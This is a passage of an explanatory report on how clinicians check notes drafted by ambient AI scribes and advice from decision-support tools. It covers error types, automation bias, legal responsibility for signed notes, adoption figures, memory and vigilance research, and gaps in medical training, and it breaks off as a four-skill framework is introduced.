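# How clinicians check AI-written notes and clinical advice: the skill, the training gap and proposals for practice

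## AI-written notes and advice, and the clinician who signs

An ambient AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Decision support is software that suggests a diagnosis, test, treatment or risk estimate to a clinician. Hospitals have used some forms of decision support for decades, while scribes have spread mostly since 2024. With either tool, clinicians have to decide whether text they did not write is correct, and they are responsible for it afterwards. A draft is AI-written clinical text that no clinician has yet approved. Checking means comparing a draft or recommendation with the consultation, the patient's record and clinical knowledge, then correcting, accepting or rejecting it.

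### What a clinical note is for

*Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra, 2026) lists four aims of the clinical note, roughly in the order they arose. The note reminds the clinician who wrote it what they found and thought. It gives colleagues the same information so that someone else can take over the patient's care. It is the legal and administrative record used for billing and in any malpractice case. Because patients can now often read their own notes, it also explains their care to them.

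In 1968, the physician Lawrence Weed introduced a layout for clinical notes that is now common. Its headings are abbreviated as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician observes or measures), assessment (what the clinician thinks is wrong) and plan. An entry's meaning depends partly on its heading. For example, "back tender" under "objective" means that somebody pressed on the back, and the next doctor will rely on that.

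### From conversation to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the scribe as a chain in which each stage works only from the output of the previous one. First, a microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop turns the sound in the room into numbers. Anything that nobody says aloud is lost at this stage, such as a gesture, a swelling that the doctor sees but does not mention, or unspoken reasoning. In the study *Ambient scribe in general practice*, general practitioners (GPs) had to add examination findings by hand because they had not spoken them in enough detail.

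Speech recognition then converts the sound into a transcript, choosing the words that best fit both the audio and the patterns in its training data. Further processing assigns the words to speakers. Mistakes at this step can change the meaning even when every word is correct. For example, the doctor's question may be recorded as the patient's statement, or a mother's illness as the patient's own. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that speech recognition often drops or mishears "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the patient's only yes or no. It also cites a test on dictated orthodontic records in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes.

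The transcript then goes to a large language model, a program trained on large quantities of text to predict the next word. The model generates the note from the transcript, instructions about format and, in some products, parts of the patient's existing record. Unlike a transcript, which should contain everything, a note should contain only what is clinically relevant, in the right place. The model therefore makes selections that a clinician used to make, and it produces smooth prose whether or not those selections are good.

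The clinician's remaining task is to "review, edit, and sign", according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's adoption of a scribe. The approved text then enters the electronic health record. Some products require copying and pasting, which adds the risk of putting the text in another patient's file. O´Kane and colleagues describe the clinician's role as changing from author to editor. Having been in the consultation gives the clinician a large advantage over every earlier stage of the process. However, the recording may be gone by the time the clinician reviews the draft. Products differ in what they keep, and guidance from NHS England, which runs the health service there, recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. Without audio or a transcript, the clinician checks the draft against memory and whatever was already in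 the record.

### How decision support differs

Decision support includes several kinds of tools. The uses of hospital AI listed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) include predicting risks such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), helping to read medical images and recommending treatments. A newer kind of tool answers typed clinical questions. One such service, OpenEvidence, had 703,265 active users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, according to a JAMA study described in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors.

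A note has a source, which is the conversation, examination and patient record that the draft should match. If the doctor said one gram and the draft has half a gram, the draft is already wrong at signing. An estimate that a patient has a 30% risk of sepsis has no such source. The clinician can only weigh it against the patient's condition, other findings and general medical knowledge, and the outcome may be bad even if the clinician acts sensibly on it. Advice is hardest to weigh on topics the clinician knows least about, and clinicians do consult these services on such topics. About 70% of the surgeons' questions to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics.

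The two tasks overlap in the note's assessment section, where a scribe can insert a judgement that the clinician never made. In the outpatient trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, one doctor complained that the tool had jumped to conclusions that were not the doctor's own. A clinician checking such a line has to compare it with the transcript and also decide whether it is clinically sound.

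### Five errors in one telephone call

Suppose a 61-year-old man phones his GP about back pain he has had for three weeks. He takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The call and the draft below are invented.

| Words spoken on the call | Text in the draft | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| The patient mentions that he has "lost about six kilos since spring, without trying" | No mention of weight | Omitted warning symptom |
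| The GP advises "two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day" | "Paracetamol 500 mg four times daily" | Wrong dose |
| The GP explains, "I can't examine your back over the phone, so come in tomorrow" | "On examination: lower back mildly tender, leg strength normal" | Examination that never happened |
| The GP begins, "I'll add naproxen," then stops: "Actually no, not with apixaban" | "Naproxen started" | Retracted treatment recorded as given |
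| The patient adds that hay fever is a nuisance "but it's the back that frightens me" | Hay fever first, in four accurate lines; back pain second, in one | Correct facts, wrongly weighted |

A colleague who read only the draft would think the caller had hay fever, a minor back strain and a normal physical examination. In fact, nobody has examined him, and he has new back pain and unexplained weight loss, which together can point to cancer. If the colleague acts on the draft's medication line, the caller will also take an anti-inflammatory that raises his risk of bleeding.

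Four of the five errors closely resemble ones that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. The consultations were recordings and written scenarios, so no patient was at risk. How often such errors occur is contested, because the count depends heavily on how strictly the reviewer judges.

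An omission is something clinically relevant in the source that the draft leaves out, wholly or partly. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason for urgent contact, but the draft attached it to the instruction about routine booking and so left out the urgency.

The dose error closely follows a real one, in which a clinician specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and the draft gave half that amount. Errors of this kind are the easiest to settle because the number can be checked directly against the source.

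A hallucination is a statement in the draft that nothing in the source supports, such as the invented back examination. In the real telephone consultation that resembles that example, the clinician said that an examination would normally come at this point but was impossible, yet the draft included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues found another in the draft from a consultation about chest pain. The patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, but the draft recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

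The naproxen line fits neither definition well, because somebody did say the word and a reviewer who searches the transcript for it will find it. Fox and colleagues found the same pattern when a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and the drafts recorded the splint as applied. They sort errors using a scheme from earlier research on scribes, which has classes for omissions, additions, wrong output and misplaced text, but they found no published category for the mechanism behind this error. All their examples come from a single consultation written up by two products, so they show that the error occurs but not how common it is.

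Wrong weighting is even harder to identify, because each line of the hay fever passage would match the transcript. A doctor in the outpatient trial said that after a visit that covered several problems, the tool "emphasised the more minor problems". Kuhn lists disproportionate emphasis on secondary concerns among the faults that arise when the model generates the note. A reviewer can detect this fault only by asking what the consultation was mainly about.

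Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. O'Kane and colleagues expect the risk to grow as drafts become more fluent, because clinicians may check a polished note with a serious error less closely than a rough one.

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer resists it. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. If a GP catches three of the five errors in the draft above (the dose, the examination and the naproxen) and also "corrects" two of twenty sound statements, the hit rate is three in five and the false-alarm rate is one in ten. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who flags every line will catch every error but also wrongly flag every sound statement.

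### What the signature means

A clinician who signs a draft makes it part of the record and vouches for it. Kuhn sets out the professional position that clinicians remain responsible for the content of the notes they sign, including notes a scribe drafted, and that a missed error can affect later treatment, billing and liability. Under the standard Chen and colleagues give for the legal record, undocumented care is treated as not having happened, and a note must not include care that did not happen. A GP who signed the draft about the man with back pain would break both parts of this standard, because the draft omits his weight loss and includes an examination that was never done.

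It is less clear what a signature proves about how carefully the clinician read the note. In *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026) list ambiguity over attestation, the signer's formal statement about the note, as a risk of using scribes in specialist training. They recommend that institutions require explicit review of each AI draft, keep a record of edits, and have a faculty member countersign whatever a trainee produces with a scribe. (The paper's affiliations include Suki, which sells a scribe.) Rhode Island law requires a review of the note, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. O´Kane and colleagues worry that the signature could serve mainly to shift blame, making clinicians "liability sinks" for the software's errors.

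Advice from decision support needs no signature of its own. The clinician takes responsibility for it by ordering the test or writing the prescription.

### How widely clinicians use these tools

The best recent figures for individual doctors come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 US physicians answered in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question about use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The more widely quoted 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. For the uses closest to the signed note, the figures are lower:

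| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

None of these categories is limited to ambient scribes, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how many physicians sign scribe drafts.

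The figures for hospitals are much higher. Richwine and colleagues analysed answers collected from 2,203 US hospitals between April and October 2025, and estimate that 73% used ambient documentation and 54% used AI for clinical decision support. A hospital counts as a user even if few of its doctors have the tool, which probably explains most of the gap. In Britain, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) found in *Ambient AI in primary care* that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using a scribe in August 2025 and another 39% intended to. They recruited the GPs through an online network for doctors and warn that digitally engaged GPs may be over-represented.

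The use of AI scribes can grow quickly once a health system commits to them. In the services described in *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, the share of consultations with a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in the sixteen months to December 2025.

### Four views of what to do

Training has not kept up with this growth. Shafazand and colleagues found no curriculum that teaches trainees to review and edit scribe output, apart from vendors' instruction in operating the software. There are four broad views on how to make the signature trustworthy, which are partly compatible but compete for the same hours and money. The first is that checking is a separate skill, which medical schools and hospitals should teach and test directly. The second, which Chen and colleagues defend, is that trainees should first show that they can write a sound note unaided,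 because a person who cannot write one is poorly placed to judge one. The third is that the conditions of review should come before the reviewer's skill, so clinicians need enough time, access to the source and the authority to reject a draft. The fourth is that software should do more of the checking, so that clinicians can concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong.

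## How checking a draft differs from writing one or supervising a trainee

Clinicians already write notes themselves, and senior clinicians review notes by students and junior doctors. Both tasks resemble checking an AI draft, but experience with them may not be enough preparation. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue that checking a draft is a different task, because writing and reviewing make different mental demands. The evidence for this difference comes partly from observing and interviewing clinicians, and partly from laboratory experiments outside medicine.

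### What a writer notices

Someone who writes a note has to retrieve the facts, choose among them and put them in order. For *Documentation as composing*, Bowker, Torti and Goldszmidt (2022) watched 21 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) do this for more than 110 hours in two Canadian hospitals. One resident was copying out a list of nine medicines before meeting the patient. After the seventh he stopped, wondered aloud why she was taking one of them, and opened another doctor's note to find out. A student writing up her findings realised that she had not done a full neurological examination and would have to go back. Both noticed the gaps while trying to fit one piece of information to the rest, not while looking for mistakes.

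For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto. One said that while typing during a consultation, they would sometimes think, "Why does my note look so short?" and, with the patient still in the room, ask the questions they had forgotten. Most of the AI scribes in the study produced the note only after the consultation, when it is harder to ask anything more.

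Writing does not guarantee a good note. Bowker and colleagues saw some trainees fill in every section without making sense of the contents. Their study had no comparison group, so the discoveries may have come from the time spent thinking about the patient rather than from the writing. Experienced trainees wrote much less. One third-year resident estimated that he used to write out every case before dictating it and now did so for 1–2% of cases.

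Clinicians who write their own notes also leave things out. A clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said the AI had captured many details that the clinician might have forgotten. In the outpatient trial described earlier, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes and rated the AI notes more thorough than the clinicians' own (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5). Writing a note seems to help clinicians notice questions they didn't ask more than it helps them record every answer.

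### Checking in two directions

A clinician checking a draft starts from text that is already written. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which deal with them directly. Those 13 treat the clinician's verification as the central safeguard, but Atiku found that official guidance does not define reasonable verification.

A full check has to run in two directions. The checker looks in the source for support for each statement in the draft, which catches hallucinations, wrong doses and facts attached to the wrong person. The checker also goes through the conversation, the examination and the record to see whether everything clinically relevant is in the draft, which catches omissions.

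Reading the draft alone can do part of the first job. A false statement is there on the page, where it may clash with another line, with medical knowledge or with the reader's memory. An omission leaves nothing to clash with. The invented telephone call about back pain shows the difference:

| Error in the draft | Could a reader suspect it from the draft alone? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight loss left out | No, the note looks complete without it | Going through the call for warning symptoms and looking for each in the draft |
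| Paracetamol at half the dose | Hardly, because doctors do prescribe the lower dose | Finding the dose in the call |
| Back examination that never happened | Yes, if the draft says that this was a telephone call | Looking for an examination in the call |
| Naproxen recorded as started | Yes, if the draft also lists apixaban | Finding the word in the call and reading on to "Actually no" |
| Hay fever placed above back pain | Perhaps, because the order looks odd | Asking what the patient was most worried about |

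Omissions cause the same difficulty in notes that doctors write. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital*, an audit in a cancer unit, found the section for stopped medicines in only 62% of summaries. Where it was missing, a reader could not tell whether the patient had stopped no medicines or the doctor had forgotten to list them. The audit recommends writing "nil" instead of leaving the section blank. Fixed headings therefore make some omissions visible, but only for items that have a heading.

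The omissions that AI scribes tend to make are also hard to notice. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the most frequent were patients' social and emotional circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported. A note can read well without any of these, but if a normal finding is absent, a later reader may not know whether anyone looked for an abnormality.

Some false statements are equally hard to spot. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists errors that reviewers found by comparing AI summaries with the original notes. One summary described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. Another reported a negative result as positive on HINTS, a set of eye-movement tests that helps identify strokes in dizzy patients. Both statements would look ordinary to anyone without the original note.

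A statement can also have some support and still claim too much, so finding a matching passage in the transcript does not show that the draft reports it fairly. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician had asked a patient about hearing voices, and the draft said that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician thought this was a very good translation, but the paper cautions that such wording can imply a specific assessment that the clinician did not make in that form, or at all.

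The transcript also doesn't always contain everything the note needs. One of the Toronto doctors saw a patient with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread) and talked with her about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both of them knew about the cancer, so it did not come up, and the draft did not mention it. A checker who compared that draft with a perfect transcript would have found nothing missing. To notice the omission, the checker would have needed the patient's record or the doctor's own knowledge of the patient.

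Checking a draft against the patient's record takes time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed more than seven minutes on average to read and understand a simulated general-practice record, while a standard GP appointment in England lasts ten minutes. In practice, a clinician will check selected parts of the record, and choosing them already requires a view of what matters for this patient.

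Comparing in both directions does not establish whether the note has the right emphasis. In their four-part framework of skills for reviewing drafts, Raka and colleagues separate detecting errors from "clinical reconciliation", which means judging whether the note gives each problem the right weight and reflects how the clinician reached the assessment. They expect this skill to come later in training, because students cannot judge priorities before they know what is clinically relevant.

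A checker who finds a fault must choose between repairing the draft and starting again. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on physicians who work with Burdick, whose project concerns AI in messages to patients. They say that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Burdick says that changing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when physicians edit less than 30%. These are impressions about messages and may not hold for notes.

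### What a supervisor can ask

Like a clinician checking an AI scribe's draft, a supervisor reviewing a trainee's note is checking text they did not write. The clinician was at the consultation, which the supervisor often did not see, but the supervisor can ask the trainee questions.

Bowker and colleagues watched two supervisors find the weak point in a student's presentation by asking about, or working out, how the student had arrived at the information. In one case, a student presented a patient together with a list of medicines. The resident supervising him had read the same records, recognised that the list came from an old discharge summary, and told him to go and ask the patient. In the other, a senior resident interrupted a presentation because the chart mentioned a heart condition that the student did not seem to have read about, and sent the student back to the patient as well.

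A draft from an AI scribe usually comes without that history. Huang and colleagues point out that a human scribe can ask for clarification and use clinical training to interpret what happens in the room, while the software works only from the audio. One of their participants, a doctor, recalled finding an unfamiliar statement in a draft and putting the odds at "50/50" that the patient had said it without the doctor hearing or that the software had made it up.

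A supervisor can also see when a trainee hesitates. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, argue that language models remove many of these signs of doubt. The wording is confident even when the model's internal certainty is low. The exchange is also private, so no colleague looks doubtful or asks a follow-up question. Clinicians normally "perk up" and pay closer attention when something makes them uncomfortable, but a fluent answer may prevent that discomfort. Hunton and colleagues base this argument on earlier research into how clinicians handle uncertainty and did not test it experimentally. They are mainly concerned with decision support, where the problem is greater because clinicians often ask for advice at the limits of their own knowledge.

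In the 18 pairs of notes from the outpatient trial, reviewers scored the AI notes higher for organisation (4.67 against 3.89) but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with so few notes. Still, the better-organised notes were no more accurate, so a checker should not take good organisation as a sign that the facts are right.

AI errors can also differ from the ones a supervisor has learned to expect. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss someone else's chemotherapy orders, and the draft included the discussion. A trainee might forget the transplant or get its date wrong, but would be unlikely to assign it to the wrong person. One of the Toronto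 doctors had a patient who mentioned heartburn in passing, and the draft listed it as the main diagnosis.

However, clinicians can learn which mistakes a tool tends to make, much as supervisors get to know a trainee. Parikh, an oncologist, told the medical news service MDedge that within a week of testing a tool he had noticed it recording that prostate cancer had progressed when a blood marker rose slightly, within its normal variation. He reviewed all his notes and caught the mistake easily. This knowledge helps with errors that recur, but a software update may make it out of date.

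### Checking against memory

When there is no recording, the clinician must check much of the draft against memory. Writing a note depends heavily on recall, which means producing a fact with little prompting. Reading a draft depends more on recognition, which means judging whether a fact on the page is familiar. Recognition is usually easier, so a draft can remind clinicians of details they would have forgotten if they had written the note themselves.

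Its weakness is that false details can also feel familiar if they fit the context. In Roediger and McDermott's experiments in *Creating False Memories* (1995), people heard lists of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". They later claimed to recognise "sleep", which was not on the list, about as often as words they had heard. Similarly, a note about back pain might include an examination that never happened. The examination fits the rest of the note, and the doctor may have examined several other patients' backs that week.

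A written account can also affect what its reader remembers. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car accident that included a stop sign, then asked some of them a question that mentioned a yield sign instead. Of that group, 41% later picked the correct slide, compared with 75% of those whose question had named the right sign. Psychologists have disagreed about whether the wrong wording changes the memory or fills a gap where there was none. In either case, a clinician who relied on memory to check a draft would be likely to miss such an error.

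These findings come from laboratory studies of word lists and slides, and a doctor who has just spent fifteen minutes with a patient may remember far more. The closest clinical evidence is weak. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, medical students wrote their own notes after a practice consultation, then saw an AI version and combined the two. Of ten elements, only the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit) changed in quality, and it got worse. The trial did not test what the students remembered, so influence from the AI text is only one possible explanation.

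Writing may also strengthen the memory that a later check needs. The generation effect, named by Slamecka and Graf in *The Generation Effect* (1978), is the finding that people remember information better when they have produced it than when they have read it. Some of their participants read pairs of words, while others produced the second word from a clue, such as an opposite of "long" that begins with "s". Participants remembered words better when they had produced them. The size of the effect depends on the test. In the notes *Generation effect*, Matuschak quotes a 2010 paper by Karpicke and Zaromb, according to which people given no cues often recall no more from lists they generated than from lists they read, and sometimes recall less.

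Some clinicians report a similar loss. Five of the 17 Toronto doctors said they remembered patients less well since starting to use a scribe. One used to get the whole picture within 15 seconds of rereading a note from the previous month, but could not with the scribe's notes. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, a few users said the automated summaries did not remind them of the consultation the way their own notes did.

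Both findings rest on clinicians' own reports, and neither study tested their memory. The Toronto doctor suspected that taking notes mattered, not how the note was presented, while Huang and colleagues think the note's format also played a part. AHRQ, the US government agency for healthcare quality research, applies the generation effect to scribes but says only that clinicians "may" have poorer recall.

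Delay also makes checking harder. Another of the Toronto doctors described having to remember what the draft had left out and what it should not contain, without knowing whether there would be time to fix it between patients or only at the end of the day.

### Errors that seldom come

A checker has to stay alert through many drafts that need little correction. Mackworth studied this kind of work in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His participants watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps for up to two hours and reported the occasional double step. They began to miss more of these within the first half-hour. The experiment is more relevant to a clinician who works through a day's drafts in one sitting. It is a poor model of a single check, which takes minutes and requires reading.

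People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, and this has little to do with tiredness. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. At those rates, a thousand images would produce 35 misses in the first case and three in the second. If the same pattern held for clinical notes, clinicians checking better drafts would miss fewer errors in total, but they would be more likely to miss each error that remained.

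It is uncertain how well this applies to AI drafts. Small slips may not be rare, though errors that could seriously harm a patient are less frequent. Correcting spellings and pronouns all day might keep a clinician alert, or might lead them to look only for those errors. Drawing on research into how people monitor other automated systems, AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if AI models seldom make mistakes.

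According to Raka and colleagues, writing calls on slow, effortful "System 2" thinking, while a fluent draft invites fast "System 1" acceptance. These labels loosely describe how much effort someone makes, which they did not measure in clinicians. Clinicians can also write a routine note with little thought, or check a draft slowly and with suspicion. Hit and false-alarm rates are a better measure of how well someone checks than a label for their style of thinking.

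### What proofreading research adds

Laboratory experiments do not consistently show that people are better at finding errors in their own writing, as they should be if checking is harder because someone else produced the text. In one experiment, people wrote an essay for 30 minutes and proofread it 20 minutes later. They caught fewer errors in it than in a stranger's essay they had never seen, but they did best with a stranger's essay when they had first read a correct version. A follow-up with a two-week gap suggested that people had trouble with their own essays because they were extremely familiar with them, not because they had written them. More recent eye-tracking experiments found no reliable disadvantage in proofreading one's own text.

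Other results suggest that writers notice some details more easily in their own text. When a computer inserted small wrong words into people's own passages, their familiarity with the text seemed to make those words stand out. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searching for a particular letter missed it less often in their own essays than in strangers' essays.

All of these tasks concern letters and words. A clinician checking a draft also needs to know whether a well-formed sentence is true and whether anything is missing, and none of the experiments tested this. A stranger's text may therefore be easier to proofread but still harder to check against a consultation.

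In this research, readers also missed wrong words more often than misspellings, and they missed more errors in words that the context made predictable. These two findings probably matter more for AI drafts, because language models rarely misspell and tend to choose predictable wording. Their mistakes may often be the kind readers overlook.

The claim that writing and checking differ is therefore most defensible when limited. Writers gather and select the information themselves, so they have chances to notice gaps that readers of a finished draft do not. This does not imply that people are generally better at checking their own text.

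### How far existing practice transfers

Clinicians have long signed for text and orders that other people prepared. The closest legal parallel to signing an AI-written note is countersigning a trainee's note, because the senior doctor takes responsibility for another person's words. But finding errors in a trainee's note depends on being able to question the trainee. A supervisor who only reads and signs is as likely to miss omissions as anyone who reads a draft alone.

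Experience of checking dictation helps less with checking an AI scribe's draft than the similar technology suggests. Bowker and colleagues watched trainees dictate their admission notes, and the students among them usually read from a handwritten version. They had decided what to include before they spoke. A doctor checking dictated text mainly looks for misheard words, comparing the text with what he or she meant to say. A scribe's draft can also contain misheard words, but the model has chosen the content too, so the clinician also has to check what it included and left out.

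Verifying a prescription is a more systematic kind of check. A pharmacist compares the drug, dose and timing with the patient's allergies, other medicines and condition. The same routine suits the medication lines of a note and would probably catch naproxen for the man on apixaban. It could easily miss the error in his paracetamol dose, because the lower dose is safe. The routine tests whether a treatment is acceptable for the patient, but a note must also report what the clinician advised.

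Radiotherapy departments check for omissions in chart rounds, where several staff members go through patients' records together against a fixed list of items. *Ten-year results of quality assurance in radiotherapy chart round* covers 2,597 patients in one such programme between 1999 and 2009. The reviewers found 105 cases in which imaging results were missing or not properly documented, and 45 in which histology results (from the laboratory examination of tissue) were. Staff later corrected 48 of the imaging cases and 29 of the histology cases, so finding an omission did not ensure that anyone corrected it. The list works because radiotherapy records need the same items each time. A GP's list could include weight loss for every patient with back pain, but it could not cover everything a patient might say.

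Clinicians also have long experience of reusing ready-made text, but it gives little reason to expect that they will check AI drafts carefully. Electronic records let them copy an earlier note into a new one. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, describes clinicians under time pressure doing this without carefully rereading the text, which many of them had written themselves, and so leaving outdated and inaccurate information in the record.

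## The case for teaching checking as a skill of its own

Hospitals that use AI scribes rely on clinicians to catch errors before a draft enters the patient's record. Raka and colleagues point out that this works only if clinicians look for the errors and can find them. They say published research has not established that clinicians do either, because studies of scribes have focused on time, workload and burnout. They therefore argue that medical schools and hospitals should treat checking as a clinical skill, with its own exercises and tests.

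The argument for teaching checking as its own skill starts from the difference between writing notes and checking them. If the two make different demands, years of writing notes will not by themselves make a clinician good at checking them.

Trainees also have strong reasons to use scribes. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres, in which those who adopted a scribe spent on average 13 minutes less in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled work, and residents spent 94 minutes less. In a pilot at Yale with 47 trainees, average scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 56.3 to 43.3 within two months. Raka and colleagues expect residency programmes to adopt scribes because of these benefits, and medical students to encounter them on their first hospital placements. None of these figures measures how well the trainees read their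 drafts, so the 94 minutes saved could reflect efficient checking or hardly any checking.

### What medical schools teach

In May 2026, Raka and colleagues reviewed public material from the 25 US medical schools with the most National Institutes of Health funding. Thirteen schools showed some interest in AI education. Two had made AI part of the core curriculum for medical students and two were running pilots, while the rest had published nothing about including it in their teaching. None of the curricula explicitly covered ambient scribes.

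A search of school websites can miss a lecture on scribes or a workshop in one hospital department. The best-funded research schools are also not typical of American medical schools. Raka and colleagues do not explain how they searched or what they counted as interest.

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) found much higher numbers when it asked schools directly. It received answers from 182 of 208 schools, nearly all in the US. According to the AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025), 140 of the 182 covered AI in the academic year 2023–24, and 107 covered it in required teaching. If the 25 schools that Raka and colleagues studied were like the others, about 15 of them would have had required teaching on AI that year. Two years later, Raka and colleagues found it at two of the 25.

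The counts probably differ because of what each includes. A school could answer yes to the AAMC because of a single lecture, whereas Raka and colleagues looked for formal integration into the curriculum. In the survey, 60 schools said their required teaching covered basic AI concepts, 57 said it covered social, ethical and legal questions, and 41 said it covered AI in the delivery of care. The published results have no category for checking AI-written notes, so the survey does not contradict the finding about scribes. It does suggest that far more than two of the 25 schools teach something about AI.

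Even an ambitious curriculum may not include practice in checking. Stanford has required AI training for all its medical and physician assistant students since autumn 2025. Taheri, Foroughi and Parang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Integration in U.S. Healthcare Professional Degree Programs*, list the training's four parts as foundational knowledge, clinical integration, ethical and legal frameworks, and critical appraisal of models. Appraising a model means judging how well it performs in general, and a student could do that well but still miss a wrong dose in a particular draft.

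Other searches fit Shafazand and colleagues' finding that trainees get little teaching on scribes beyond vendors' instruction. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribe guidance lags for residents* describes a study whose researchers searched PubMed and the websites of five major medical societies and found no directives on using scribes in residency programmes. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 articles in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*. Some said that doctors and students should learn to detect AI errors, but the review found concrete guidance unclear. Its searches ended in September 2023, before scribes had spread widely. All of these searches relied on published material, so each could have missed the same unpublished local teaching.

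One internal medicine residency programme has reported on a six-month pilot in which 48 residents produced nearly 1,000 notes with an AI scribe, or about 20 each, less than one a week. Raka and colleagues describe the report as one of the first to include the views of both residents and their teachers. The pilot's researchers warned that without deliberate action "trainees may become passive editors rather than active authors of care", and they proposed seven rules for using scribes in training. AUPO's summary, *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), lists mastering documentation before using AI and editing every draft among these rules. Compulsory editing does not ensure careful checking, since a resident can comply by changing a few words. Raka and colleagues know of no study, including this one, that measured whether trainees catch the errors in their drafts.

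### What the standards ask for

National standards already require trainees to document accurately. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* notes that the AAMC lists documenting a clinical encounter among 13 core activities that students should be able to perform when they enter residency. For residents, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programmes, sets "milestones" for their progress. Rehman (2026), in *Ambient AI in Residency Training*, observes that one of these covers accurate patient documentation, but that AI drafts also require residents to evaluate, edit and verify the text and integrate it with their own reasoning.

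These standards date from when trainees usually wrote their own notes, so an accurate note was good evidence of the trainee's ability. With an AI scribe, a resident could meet the same standards by signing drafts that happened to be correct. To test whether the resident can check a draft, an assessor needs one with known errors.

National bodies have begun to write guidance on AI in general. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has decided to develop model learning objectives and teaching materials. The AAMC has been preparing national AI competencies for students, residents and practising doctors, and its *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* gives autumn 2026 as the target for the final report. According to Taheri and colleagues, the subjects include foundational knowledge, clinical decision-making, ethics and communication. These competencies could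 lead schools to teach checking, but schools would still need exercises and a way to mark them.

Raka and colleagues compare the arrival of AI scribes with that of electronic health records. Hospitals adopted the records quickly, but medical schools largely restricted students' access and did not set up formal training. Schools worried about billing, note quality and patient safety, much as they do about AI scribes now. Years later, a systematic review found serious gaps in training for students and residents. The AMA eventually called for structured teaching after seeing that poor preparation was affecting first-year residents.

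The paper concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because electronic records replaced an older system, whereas scribes add to an existing one. Another difference strengthens the case for teaching checking. A resident who cannot find the right screen in an electronic record knows it at once and can ask a colleague, but one who signs a draft with a missing symptom usually hears nothing and may take the silence as a sign of having checked well. People can learn to use an electronic record on the job, but ordinary work gives them little feedback on the errors they miss when checking.

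### Four skills and how to practise them

Raka and colleagues divide the reviewer's task into four domains: error detection, clinical reconciliation, independent generation and trust calibration.

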